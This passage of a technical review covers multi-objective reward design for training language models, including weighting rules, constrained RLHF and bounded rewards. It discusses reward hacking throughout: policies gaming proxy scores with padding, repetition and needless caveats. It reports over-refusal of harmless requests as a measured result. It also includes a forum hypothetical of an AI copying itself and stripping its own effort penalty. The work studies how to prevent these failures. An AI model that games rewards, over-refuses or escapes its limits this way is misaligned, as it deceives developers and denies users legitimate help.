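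Allowing a policy to randomise can change the answer. A policy that chooses A half the time and B half the time averages 5 on each objective, which dominates C. Vamplew and colleagues distinguish two criteria that disagree here. The *expected scalarised return* aggregates the scores of each outcome and then averages the results, so the mixed policy scores 2.40 and C wins with 3.22. The *scalarised expected return* averages the scores on each objective first and then aggregates them, so the mixed policy scores $2\ln 6 = 3.58$ and beats C.

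For a chatbot, A could be a helpful but harmful answer and B a refusal. Alternating between them looks balanced on average, but every answer is either harmful or useless. A developer can prevent this by combining each answer's scores before averaging across answers, which is also the natural order in policy-gradient training.

*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) describes the inability to reach non-convex parts of the front as a serious problem for language models. The problem is narrower if only average scores matter. A model that could represent every distribution over answers could mix them freely, which would eliminate the non-convex parts. Real models can't represent every distribution, so some non-convex parts may remain.

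### How far a concave rule restrains an exploit

A function is *concave* if its slope never increases, so each extra point is worth no more than the last. Suppose an honest answer scores 10 on each of two rewards, while an exploit scores far more than 10 on one and only 1 on the other. The table compares four ways of combining the scores.

| Rule | Honest (10, 10) | Exploit (50, 1) | Larger exploit (200, 1) |
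|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 20 | 51 | 201 |
| Sum of logarithms | 4.61 | 3.91 | 5.30 |
| Sum of $1 - e^{-x/10}$ | 1.26 | 1.09 | 1.10 |
| Minimum | 10 | 1 | 1 |

Both exploits win under a plain sum. Under a sum of logarithms, only the exploit that scores 200 wins, and the one that scores 50 loses. Adding logarithms ranks answers by the product of their scores, so the exploit wins once its high score passes 100. Taking logarithms therefore raises the score an exploit needs but does not rule the exploit out, and a reward model with no upper limit may eventually give a score that high.

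The function $1 - e^{-x/10}$ never exceeds 1, so an exploit that scores 1 on the other reward totals less than 1.10, below the honest answer's 1.26. But the rule also barely distinguishes a score of 50 from a score of 200 when the difference is real. Taking the minimum, known as *maximin*, is stricter, since improving any score but the lowest earns nothing.

None of these rules rejects an exploit that raises one score and leaves the other at 10, because they can only use a conflict between objectives if it shows up in the scores.

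Logarithms also depend on where each scale has its zero. If the developer adds 100 to every score, the honest answer scores 110 and 110, and the smaller exploit scores 150 and 101. The exploit now has the higher product, 15,150 against 12,100. This matters for learned reward models because training on comparisons fixes only the gaps between scores and leaves the zero arbitrary. Smith and colleagues list the choice of zero-point as an open question.

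They favour a *soft maximin*, which gives priority to the objectives doing worst without ignoring the others. It gives diminishing returns to gains and exponentially growing costs to losses. One such function is

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \ln(x+1) & \text{if } x > 0 \\ 1 - e^{-x} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A loss of 2 on one objective gives $f(-2) = -6.39$, so offsetting it takes a gain of about 594 on another objective. Offsetting a loss of 5 takes a gain of about $10^{64}$. The rule therefore permits small trade-offs but in practice prevents large ones. Smith and colleagues report that an agent using a flexible rule of this kind solved a simple bottle-carrying task faster than one that had to satisfy a safety threshold before pursuing its main goal.

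A very cautious rule can also cause *decision paralysis*. With enough objectives, every available action may harm at least one of them, so the agent never acts. Smith and colleagues suggest that this may sometimes be useful as a signal that the agent should ask a person.

### Objectives with a target

Under a concave rule, more is still better, if only slightly. Pihlakas argues that this is wrong for many goals, and that AI systems should learn the difference between "enough" and "too much". Pihlakas's model is *homeostasis*, the self-regulation that keeps a body's temperature within its range.

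A simple homeostatic objective gives each quantity $x_i$ a target $t_i$ and penalises the squared distance from it:

$$U = -\sum_i (x_i - t_i)^2$$

With targets of 10, the honest answer in the table gets 0, the exploit with a score of 50 gets −1,681, and the larger exploit gets −36,181, so a more extreme exploit now does worse. The rule also penalises an exploit whose harm doesn't show up in any other score, since (50, 10) gets −1,600. Squaring encourages balance too, because missing one target by 4 lowers the reward by 16, while missing four targets by 1 each lowers it by only 4.

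Pihlakas proposes diminishing returns instead of a target for money and other resources, since people can usefully store more of them than they need now. Pihlakas also expects agents with bounded goals to be easier to interrupt and correct, since each goal matters less once the agent has nearly met it.

Ichihara and colleagues' length reward is a mild version of the same idea. An answer within 10% of the reference length scores 1, and the score falls as answers get shorter or longer than that. An answer twice as long as the reference scores 0.55.

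How well a target works depends on how well the developer knows where to set it. In the earlier example with 100 answers, the honest answer had a proxy reward of 1.0 and the exploit had 1.5. A target of 1.0 gives the honest answer the highest score, but a target of 1.3 gives it to the exploit, which is closer to 1.3. Pihlakas acknowledges that a badly set target can itself cause harm. A target also removes only the incentive to push a measurement too far. If the target is 10, a policy that can fake a reading of 10 still gets the full reward.

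### Objections from the forum discussions

Vamplew and colleagues responded to *Reward is Enough*, a paper by David Silver and others, which proposes that maximising a single reward could produce general intelligence. The paper's example is an agent that earns a point for each round pebble it collects, and learns to use tools, persuade people and build a corporation to collect more. Vamplew and colleagues saw this as a warning, because the reward gives such an agent no reason to stop.

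*Reward is Enough* allows for several objectives by combining them into one weighted reward. Vamplew and colleagues would rather give the agent a separate score for each objective, along with a function that describes what its users want. The agent could then learn policies for many possible functions at once and switch when users' priorities change. It could also explain its choices, for example by reporting that a slightly slower route halves the risk of hitting someone. They concede that this takes more computation, especially with many objectives, and that the algorithms are less mature.

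One reader asked Smith and colleagues whether their method was just single-objective reinforcement learning with a more complicated objective, since the agent maximises $S(V)$, where $V$ is the list of scores and $S$ is the rule that combines them. Smith replied that the agent learns a separate value for each objective and combines them only when it chooses an action, but accepted that the label was partly a matter of semantics. The reader thought separate values were useful because people could inspect them and change the combining rule while the agent was running.

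The objection is stronger for language models trained with GRPO. Training combines the scores into one advantage before each update, and the finished model has no separate values to inspect or reweight. Developers can still record each reward during training, which makes it easier to notice one rising while another falls, but they would have to retrain the model to change the balance between rewards.

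Another commenter raised a problem with homeostatic goals. Suppose an AI system's goal is to have exactly 100 paperclips in a bin, with a small penalty for extra effort. The system might copy its own code, remove the penalty from the copy, and leave the copy to guard the bin with unlimited effort. This would take very little effort from the original system.

Pihlakas answered that the system would remain responsible for its copy, that a properly designed copy would have the same limits, and that endless guarding would neglect other objectives. These replies hold only if some objective already registers the copy's actions and their side effects. Even if they fail, the objection is compatible with Pihlakas's claim that homeostasis is necessary for safety but not sufficient.

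### Setting the weights

Changing a reward's weight may have no effect if one objective is much easier than the other. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics runs, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps, while its accuracy fell at first. With the 7B model, lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed the share of answers that were too long. The share clearly rose only when the weight was 0.25.

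As a simplified example, suppose that a model solves 30% of problems with short answers and 55% with long ones, and that the reward is 1 for a correct answer plus $w$ for a short one. Short answers then receive an average reward of $0.30 + w$, and long ones 0.55. Short answers receive more whenever $w$ is above 0.25, so lowering $w$ from 1 to 0.5 doesn't change which kind of answer is rewarded more.

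Liu and colleagues had more success with *conditioned rewards*, which reward a short answer only if it is also correct. In the example, short answers would then receive $0.30(1 + w)$, and long answers would receive more than short ones at every weight below 0.83. In the experiment, conditioning raised the 7B model's AIME accuracy under GDPO from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%. The share of answers that were too long rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Under GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, and 29.2% of answers were too long.

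The log of training runs in *What Broke & Why* also supports making secondary rewards depend on correctness. The developers tried four versions of GDPO, and none beat their baseline, which combined the rewards into one number and gave the secondary ones only for correct answers. They attribute the failure of the basic version, which had five rewards, to a diluted correctness signal. This is consistent with Ichihara and colleagues' formula, which gives each of five uncorrelated rewards a correlation of only 0.45 with the advantage. The other failures are weaker evidence, since one run crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory.

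Conditioning the secondary rewards on correctness makes the correctness check more important, because a wrong answer that passes the check also receives the secondary rewards. Conditioning therefore works better with a check that is hard to exploit, such as comparing a final number with a known solution, than with a learned judge.

### Weights that change during training

Several methods adjust the weights automatically. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* reports that changing the weights during training produced policies that dominated those trained with fixed weights, and took fewer steps to do so.

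Other methods work with gradients. Each objective $J_i$ has a gradient $g_i$, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters improves that objective fastest. Adding the gradients can improve one objective at another's expense. The *multiple-gradient descent algorithm* (MGDA), which Jean-Antoine Désidéri published in 2012, instead chooses weights $\alpha_i$ that solve

$$\min_{\alpha}\ \Big\|\sum_i \alpha_i g_i\Big\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1,\ \alpha_i \ge 0$$

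The resulting direction improves every objective, unless no such direction exists. In that case the policy is *Pareto stationary*, and the algorithm stops.

MGDA improves all objectives at the same rate. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, object that this holds back objectives with room to improve, because the one with the smallest gradient, which training may already have nearly maximised, dominates the update. Their method, GAPO, takes these steps for each batch:

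1. Compute a separate gradient $g_i$ for each reward.
2. Divide each gradient by its length raised to a power $p$, giving $g_i/\|g_i\|^p$, with $p$ equal to 1 or 2.
3. Solve the MGDA problem with these rescaled gradients.
4. Move the parameters in the resulting direction.

Li and colleagues prove that each objective then improves in proportion to $\|g_i\|^p$. For example, a model with two parameters might have gradients of $(10, 0)$ and $(-1, 1)$. The table shows how fast each objective changes for a small step of the same length.

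| Update rule | Objective 1 | Objective 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | +9.94 | −0.88 |
| MGDA | +0.91 | +0.91 |
| GAPO, $p = 1$ | +3.83 | +0.54 |
| GAPO, $p = 2$ | +6.40 | +0.13 |

GAPO with $p = 1$ uses only the direction of each gradient, so multiplying a reward by 10 does not change the update. It does change the update in MGDA and in GAPO with $p = 2$, so a developer who uses either should first put the rewards on a common scale.

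A variant called P-GAPO lets users set preferences $\lambda_i$ that add up to 1. It moves in the direction $\sum_i \lambda_i\, g_i/\|g_i\|$, which is the same direction as GAPO with $p = 1$ when there are two objectives with equal preferences. With unequal preferences, P-GAPO no longer guarantees that every objective improves. In the example, preferences of 0.8 and 0.2 would make objective 2 worse.

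Storing a full gradient for every objective takes a lot of memory, so Li and colleagues use only the gradients of the model's last layer. The guarantee therefore holds for changes to that layer and is approximate for the rest of the model.

GAPO also treats a large gradient as a sign that an objective needs more work. That may be a mistake when a proxy is flawed, because Ackermann and colleagues saw the gradient grow as reward hacking began. More generally, improving every proxy at once includes improving the one with the exploit. (GAPO's measured trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness are a separate question.)

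Automatic weighting suits objectives that are about equally important and have about equally reliable proxies. Ichihara and colleagues warn against equal weights when objectives differ in importance, as safety and style do, or when some reward models are less reliable than others. Training statistics don't show how important each objective is. A rule that gives more weight to whichever score is lagging could also put the most pressure on the least reliable proxy, and might undo a developer's decision to give that proxy little weight.

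In those cases, developers should fix the weights before training, along with the reward scales that give them meaning. Fixed weights also make runs comparable, since runs with different weights optimise for different goals. Vamplew and colleagues are right that people's priorities change, but people can revise the weights between runs and record why. Some requirements are minimums, which no weight expresses well. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, therefore maximises one objective while keeping the others above set thresholds.

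## Replacing fixed weights with limits and caps

A developer may not know how many points of helpfulness are worth one point of harm, but be able to set a limit, such as allowing at most one answer in ten to break a rule. Constrained reinforcement learning maximises one objective while keeping the others within such limits, and the training algorithm works out the weights. A cap is simpler, and gives the policy no extra reward for scores above a chosen level.

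### How a limit becomes a weight

Let $J(\pi)$ be the policy's average score on the main objective and $C(\pi)$ its average violation, such as the share of answers that break a rule. The developer wants the highest $J(\pi)$ for which $C(\pi) \le d$. The *Lagrangian* combines the two using a price $\lambda$, the *multiplier*:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\big(C(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

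Training adjusts the policy to raise $L$ and the multiplier to lower it. If a policy breaks the limit, $C(\pi) - d$ is positive, and increasing the multiplier lowers $L$ without bound. If the policy meets the limit, the lowest value of $L$ is $J(\pi)$, at $\lambda = 0$. The policy with the highest worst-case $L$ is therefore the one with the highest $J(\pi)$ within the limit.

The slope of $L$ with respect to $\lambda$ is $-(C(\pi) - d)$, so a downhill step of size $\eta$ gives the update

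$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(C(\pi) - d)\big)$$

The table follows three updates with a limit of 0.10, a step size of 1 and a starting multiplier of 0.50.

| Step | Measured violation | Violation minus limit | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | +0.20 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.15 | +0.05 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.70 |

The multiplier rose in step 2 even though violations had halved, because the policy was still over the limit. It also falls slowly. If violations stayed at 0.05, the penalty would take another 14 steps to disappear.

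Between updates to $\lambda$, the policy trains on an ordinary weighted sum, $J - \lambda C$. A policy-gradient algorithm can use the advantage for the main objective minus $\lambda$ times the advantage for the violation. Soft actor-critic sets its temperature in the same way, with a minimum entropy as the limit.

### Holding each reward at its useful level

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, use limits to counter over-optimisation. They look for each reward's *proxy point*, the level at which it stops being a useful guide, and train the policy to reach that level without exceeding it.

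They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the wording matched the real line. The other came from a classifier that checked whether the two lines had the same intent, such as asking a question. The true objective was an average of six other automatic metrics, three for similarity to the real line and three for diversity. They chose these metrics because over-optimisation would show up on them, not to represent human preferences. The experiment therefore tests whether the method can control over-optimisation, but gives little evidence about whether people would like the dialogue.

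The team found the proxy points in four steps:

1. Train policies on one reward at a time, with no KL penalty, until the true objective peaks and falls.
2. Record both rewards and the true objective throughout.
3. Fit a smooth surface that predicts the true objective from the two rewards, ignoring regions with little data.
4. Take the highest point on that surface.

The highest point was at 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. These values differed from the peaks for each reward alone because the two rewards are correlated, and they worked better as targets than the separate peaks did.

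The team then compared several ways of using the proxy points.

| Method | Main objective | Treatment of each reward |
|---|---|---|
| μ-PPO | Stay close to the original model | At least the proxy point |
| ξ-PPO | Stay close to the original model | Exactly the proxy point |
| All-PPO | Maximise a weighted sum of the rewards | At most the proxy point |
| PPO-SAT | Minimise squared distance from the proxy points | No limit, fixed weights |

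ξ-PPO did best at the end of training, slightly ahead of μ-PPO, and both beat ordinary PPO. μ-PPO let the intent score drift past its proxy point, which may explain the difference. In ξ-PPO the weights $w_i$ can range from −1 to 1, and the policy trains on

$$A = \Big(2 - \sum_i w_i\Big)A_{\mathrm{KL}} + \sum_i w_i A_i$$

where $A_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the advantage for staying close to the original model. Suppose that intent is below its target and has a weight of 0.8, while METEOR is above its target and has a weight of −0.2. The policy then gains from raising intent and loses from raising METEOR further, and closeness to the original model has a weight of 1.4. This resembles a homeostatic target, except that training learns the weights.

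The team used ten preliminary runs to choose ordinary PPO's weights, the same number it used to find proxy points for the constrained methods, so the comparison was fair to PPO. ξ-PPO was also more stable than PPO when the team trained for three times as long. This makes sense because the best fixed weights depend on how long training lasts.

Moskovitz and colleagues also tested a way to find the targets within a single run. A search algorithm proposes a pair of targets, ξ-PPO trains until it reaches them, and the search algorithm uses the measured true objective to choose the next pair. This still performed well and took 256,000 training steps, compared with about 1.4 million for the ten preliminary runs and a final one. They warn that few pairs of targets were achievable in this task, so the search had a fair chance of starting near a good one.

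Like early stopping, all these methods need some access to the true objective. Their advantage is that each reward can have its own stopping point.

Later researchers have applied the same idea to learned reward models. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compares its own method with a version that has one learned reward model and one proxy point. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes a counterpart for methods that optimise against a proxy while the model is answering rather than during training. The counterpart estimates a "hacking threshold" beyond which further optimisation makes the answers worse.

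### Maximising helpfulness under a limit on harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) uses a limit to handle the conflict between helpful and harmless answers. Labellers ranked answers separately on each quality and marked every answer as safe or unsafe after considering 14 categories of harm. They agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

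The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model, and the harm rankings trained a *cost model*. The safe and unsafe labels trained the cost model to give unsafe answers positive scores and safe ones negative scores. A limit requires this fixed zero, which rankings alone do not provide.

Ideally, every answer would have a cost of zero or less. That is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so the team limited the average cost, which lets very safe answers offset harmful ones. If 90% of answers have a cost of −1 and 10% have a cost of +9, the average is zero. The limit was zero in the first round of training and −3 in the next two, which left less room for such offsets.

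The team updated the logarithm of the multiplier:

$$\ln\lambda \leftarrow \ln\lambda + \alpha\,\lambda\,(\bar C - d)$$

where $\bar C$ is a moving average of the cost and $\alpha$ is a step size. With $\lambda = 0.5$, $\alpha = 0.04$ and a cost 2 points over the limit, the multiplier rises by 4%, to 0.52. The logarithm keeps the multiplier positive and makes it react faster when it is large.

After three rounds, the share of harmful answers on the evaluation prompts had fallen from 53.08% for the starting model, Alpaca-7B, to 2.45%. Human ratings rose by 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, this means winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons with Alpaca-7B. These gains did not come from the limit alone, because the team also retrained both scoring models each round and added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers.

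A comparison with fixed weights better isolates the multiplier's effect. The team trained models on the reward minus $\nu$ times the cost, with seven values of $\nu$ from 0.01 to 100. GPT-4 judged that weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced but still did worse than Safe RLHF. The multiplier is also a weight on the cost, but it changes during training. This adjustment probably produced the gain, although an untested fixed weight might have done as well.

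Much of the work since then concerns how reliably training meets the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee about how likely the final model is to do so. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty on the excess:

$$J(\pi) - \lambda \max\big(0,\ C(\pi) - d\big)$$

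If $\lambda$ is large enough, the penalty for exceeding the limit is always greater than the reward gained, and the penalty is zero once the policy is within the limit. For example, if each extra unit of violation gains at most 0.7 units of reward, any $\lambda$ above 0.7 is enough.

A policy can also break the limit many times before training ends, as it did in the first two steps of the worked example. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore requires every policy run during training to meet the limits, including those used only to collect feedback. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves convergence for algorithms that learn from human comparisons without fitting a reward model.

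Other work applies limits to methods that learn from preference pairs. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025) tests the threshold approach that Agnihotri uses and reports results that match or beat its baselines. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) adds a multiplier to DPO. The multiplier rose while the cost was over the limit and then fell, as expected from the update rule. This stage started from a model that already had some safety training, and took 20 steps and less than an hour.

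### Rewards that level off

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) propose shaping the reward so that it has upper and lower bounds, and rises quickly at first and then levels off. They argue that very high scores are most open to hacking, while improvements at low scores are relatively safe.

Their method, *Preference as Reward* (PAR), passes each score through a sigmoid, the S-shaped function $\sigma$ that reward models already use to predict preferences:

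$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of an answer that the reference policy gives to the same prompt. The resulting reward is the probability, according to the reward model, that a person would prefer the new answer to the reference answer. The first point above the reference score raises the reward from 0.50 to 0.73. Going from 8 points above to 9 raises it by only 0.0002.

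The ceiling makes a KL penalty much more effective. Suppose an honest answer scores 3 points above the reference answer and an exploit scores 8 points above it. PAR shrinks the exploit's lead over the honest answer from 5 to 0.047. At the team's KL coefficient of 0.005, the formula for the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the exploit relative to the honest answer by $e^{1000}$ without PAR and by about 12,000 with it. If the honest answer starts out 500,000 times as likely as the exploit, it is still about 40 times as likely under PAR.

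PAR still gives the exploit a higher reward, though, and its curve is steepest near the reference score. An exploit that adds one point to an average answer's score, as padding might, therefore increases the reward substantially.

The main comparison used Gemma2-2B, a small language model trained with PPO. The table shows results after one pass through the training data. DeepSeek-V3 judged the responses against those of the starting model, and the win rates are corrected for length.

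| Treatment of the reward | Win rate (%) | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0 | 4.56 |
| No change | 0.1 | 1.93 |
| Clip to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0 | 1.26 |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid | 47.6 | 4.82 |
| Average the weights of five reward models | 60.7 | 4.73 |
| Rescale by the lowest and highest scores so far | 67.0 | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8 | 5.06 |

Clipping probably failed because its ceiling followed the running mean, so it rose with the policy's scores. In a separate test, a fixed ceiling reduced hacking, and lowering the ceiling reduced it further.

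The evidence for bounding the reward is stronger than the evidence for the exact curve. Linear rescaling by the lowest and highest scores did nearly as well as PAR. The curve has some support, because a policy trained with a shifted sigmoid that started out flat learned slowly and later hacked the reward.

Some of PAR's benefit comes from stabilising training. PPO uses a second network, the *critic*, to predict future reward, and very large scores make the critic hard to train. On a different dataset, Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B first hacked the unshaped reward, and then their proxy scores collapsed. Hacking alone does not explain that collapse. PAR prevented both problems. It helped less with GRPO, which has no critic, and Qwen3-4B did not collapse even without PAR.

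Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve the best checkpoint of a run. It mainly keeps performance good for longer, so the timing of early stopping matters less. Two of the researchers judged 200 answers from PAR runs and preferred them to the reference answers 70.0% and 71.5% of the time, close to the AI judge's 68.5%.

### Limiting an estimate of hacking

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, put the limit on hacking itself, or rather on an estimate of it. They start with a model that has already been through RLHF, and work out which parts of its reward came from exploits:

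1. Train a network to tell the model's answers from those of the model before RLHF. Its score serves as a reconstruction of the reward that RLHF optimised.
2. Use a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a network's internal activity into simpler features, to split each score into contributions from individual features.
3. Collect a small set of known hacks, about 100 to 500, and flag the features that contribute unusually much to their scores.
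4. Add up the flagged contributions to get $R_{\text{hack}}$, and the rest to get $R_{\text{clean}}$.

For a reward that favoured length, the flagged features included repetition, needless caveats and padded lists. The constrained version of the method then retrains the model to maximise the average of $R_{\text{clean}}$ while keeping the average of $R_{\text{hack}}$ below a ceiling, usually 10% to 20% of its original value. A multiplier, updated by the same rule as before, enforces the ceiling.

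The team compared this with simpler uses of the same estimate. The gold reward, the win rate at equal length, and the share of harmless requests refused come from three separate experiments.

| Method | Gold reward | Win rate (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on the proxy | 3.52 | 50.0 | 23.4 |
| KL penalty | 3.78 | 54.8 | 18.2 |
| Train on the clean part only | 4.21 | 63.5 | 10.8 |
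| Fixed penalty on the hacking part | 4.38 | 67.2 | 8.2 |
| Limit on the hacking part | 4.35 | 68.5 | 8.8 |

Most of the gain came from leaving out the hacking part, and the limit did about as well as a fixed penalty. The estimate of hacking therefore mattered more than the multiplier, which mainly saves developers from tuning the penalty by hand.

Beigi and colleagues say the constraint guarantees that hacking stays below the ceiling once training converges. The guarantee covers only hacking that the flagged features capture. The method needs examples of the hacks it is meant to find, so it can miss unfamiliar ones, and it can be applied only after a flawed training run has finished.

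### How limits and caps fail

**The measure can be wrong.** A limit applies to a measurement, and the policy can learn to exploit its errors. In the second and third rounds of Safe RLHF, the cost model correctly classified only about 85% of answers as safe or unsafe. If a policy shifts towards harmful answers that the cost model classifies as safe, the measured cost falls and the multiplier falls with it, which weakens the penalty while the policy is exploiting the error. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* makes the related point that every term added to a reward gives the policy something else to exploit.

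**The multiplier can oscillate.** Agnihotri notes that Lagrangian methods often enforce limits weakly or become unstable. In the earlier example, policies A, B and C score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). Suppose the developer maximises the first score and requires at least 4 on the second. With multiplier $\lambda$, the policies are worth $10$, $10\lambda$ and $4 + 4\lambda$, apart from a shared constant. A is best when $\lambda$ is below 1 and B when it is above 1, while C is never best. Training can therefore swing between A, which breaks the limit, and B, which scores 0 on the main objective. A mixture of 60% A and 40% B would meet the limit, averaging 6 on the first score and 4 on the second, but the final checkpoint may be close to A or B alone.

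Moskovitz and colleagues saw swings like this in All-PPO, and warn that averaging several runs can hide them. The standard theory guarantees only that the average of all the policies in a run converges, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* notes that developers cannot average a large model's parameters in this way. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proposes a method that makes the final policy converge. Simpler precautions also help. Moskovitz and colleagues bounded the multipliers and used little momentum when updating them, so that old violations did not keep a multiplier high too long.

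**The limits may be impossible to meet.** If the lowest achievable violation is 0.15 and the limit is 0.10, the multiplier in the worked example rises by at least 0.05 at every step. After 1,000 steps it exceeds 50, and the main objective has almost no influence on the policy. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) caps the multiplier in its language-model experiment. The cap keeps the multiplier from growing indefinitely, but the policy still breaks the limit, so developers should treat a multiplier stuck at its maximum as a warning.

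*IR³* could accidentally set an impossible limit, because its formula for $R_{\text{hack}}$ includes a constant unrelated to hacking. If the constant is 5 and the flagged features add 1, the original value is 6, and a limit of 20% of that value is 1.2. A model that never hacks would still score 5, which is over the limit. Developers should remove the constant before setting the limit.

**Thresholds can become outdated.** A METEOR score of 0.23 was a good target for the text that GPT-2 wrote in the preliminary runs, but a policy that reaches the same score by other means may write worse text. Retraining a reward model can also shift its scale, which makes an old threshold meaningless. Dai and colleagues dealt with this by collecting new labels from the latest model each round, retraining both scoring models and revising the limit.

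**Real improvements can earn little or no extra reward.** Under PAR, an answer that scores 4 points above the reference earns 0.982, so even a perfect answer can earn only 0.018 more. When Moskovitz and colleagues set their targets 10% too low, the policy improved faster at first but levelled off at a lower score. Targets 10% too high led to over-optimisation. A developer with only the proxy reward could easily set the targets too low or too high.

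## Experiments on whether several objectives prevent exploitation

Developers can rarely score everything people care about, so a list of objectives usually leaves something out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved that optimising an incomplete list can eventually leave people worse off than if the system had done nothing. Under their conditions, this happens even if the list omits only one thing people care about. Training experiments are more encouraging, but mainly for exploits that at least one score can detect.

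### How an incomplete list does harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that ranks content for users. People care about four things: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The overall value is the sum of the four scores. Attention and screen space are limited, so the sum of the squared scores cannot exceed 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement.

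The table shows what can happen if the scores start at 1, 1, 7 and 7 and cannot fall below zero.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Rewarded total | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midpoint | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Up to the midpoint, the system makes a good trade, gaining 4 points each in revenue and engagement and losing 2 each in diversity and well-being. After the midpoint, revenue and engagement gain about 2 points each and diversity and well-being lose 5 each, but the rewarded total keeps rising.

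The general result assumes that value increases with every attribute, that the attributes compete for limited resources, and that the system pushes its proxy as high as it can go. If such a system settles in a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum (Theorem 1). That may be tolerable if the minimum isn't very bad. Theorem 2 gives two conditions under which the overall value is certain to end up below any level one cares to name:

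- For every level of value, the achievable states that reach it form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

The first condition is also necessary for the guarantee. Suppose a point of revenue were always worth twice as much as the point of well-being it displaced. Pursuing revenue alone would then keep increasing overall value, and leaving well-being out of the objective would do no harm.

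Diminishing returns are the usual reason why the first condition holds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of attribute $s_i$ as

$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}$$

where $U$ is the overall value and $C$ measures the use of resources. It is roughly the value gained per unit of resource spent on that attribute. The condition holds if every sensitivity never increases and shrinks towards zero as its attribute grows, if $U$ and $C$ are sums of separate terms for each attribute, and if a further point of any attribute always uses at least some fixed amount of resources.

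In the recommender example, the loss is limited because the scores stop at zero. Without a floor, the loss can be far larger. Suppose that two attributes, whose levels cannot sum to more than zero, each contribute $1 - e^{-s}$ to the overall value, where $s$ is the attribute's level. If the system starts at $(-1, 1)$ and only the first attribute is rewarded, the value rises from −1.1 to 0 at $(0, 0)$, then falls to −18 at $(3, -3)$ and −146 at $(5, -5)$.

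The theorem describes the result of unlimited optimisation, and real training runs stop well before that. It also treats every score on the list as accurate, which is an optimistic assumption about the proxy. It is therefore a reason to doubt that adding objectives is enough, but not a way to predict how much harm a particular run will do.

### When another objective helps

When the designers also reward diversity, the recommender ends at 5.77 on each of the three rewarded attributes and zero on well-being, which is still unrewarded. The overall value rises from 16 at the start to 17.3, whereas it falls to 14.1 when they reward only two scores. If the scores had no floor, a low enough well-being score could still cancel the gain.

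Under Theorem 3, a designer who can reward only a few objectives should choose those with the highest sensitivity in the current state. Small improvements in the proxy are then real improvements, provided that the system is *efficient*, meaning that it gives up an omitted attribute only to improve a rewarded one. In the recommender example, the sensitivity of a score $s$ is $1/(2s)$. At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers were right to reward revenue and engagement. At the midpoint all four sensitivities are equal and the guarantee no longer holds. Beyond it, the designers should have rewarded diversity and well-being.

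The right list therefore changes as optimisation proceeds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that people update the proxy at regular intervals, and prove that this keeps improving the overall value as long as the system changes the world slowly enough between updates. This guarantee also depends on the efficiency assumption. If the system might destroy a lot of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, the guarantee no longer holds, and the policy with the best worst case is to switch the system off immediately.

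A second remedy is to hold the omitted attributes constant, so that any gain on the rewarded ones is a true gain, but nobody has a complete list of the omitted attributes. A KL penalty is a crude version of this remedy because it discourages all changes from the reference policy, including desirable ones.

### Several reward models for one objective

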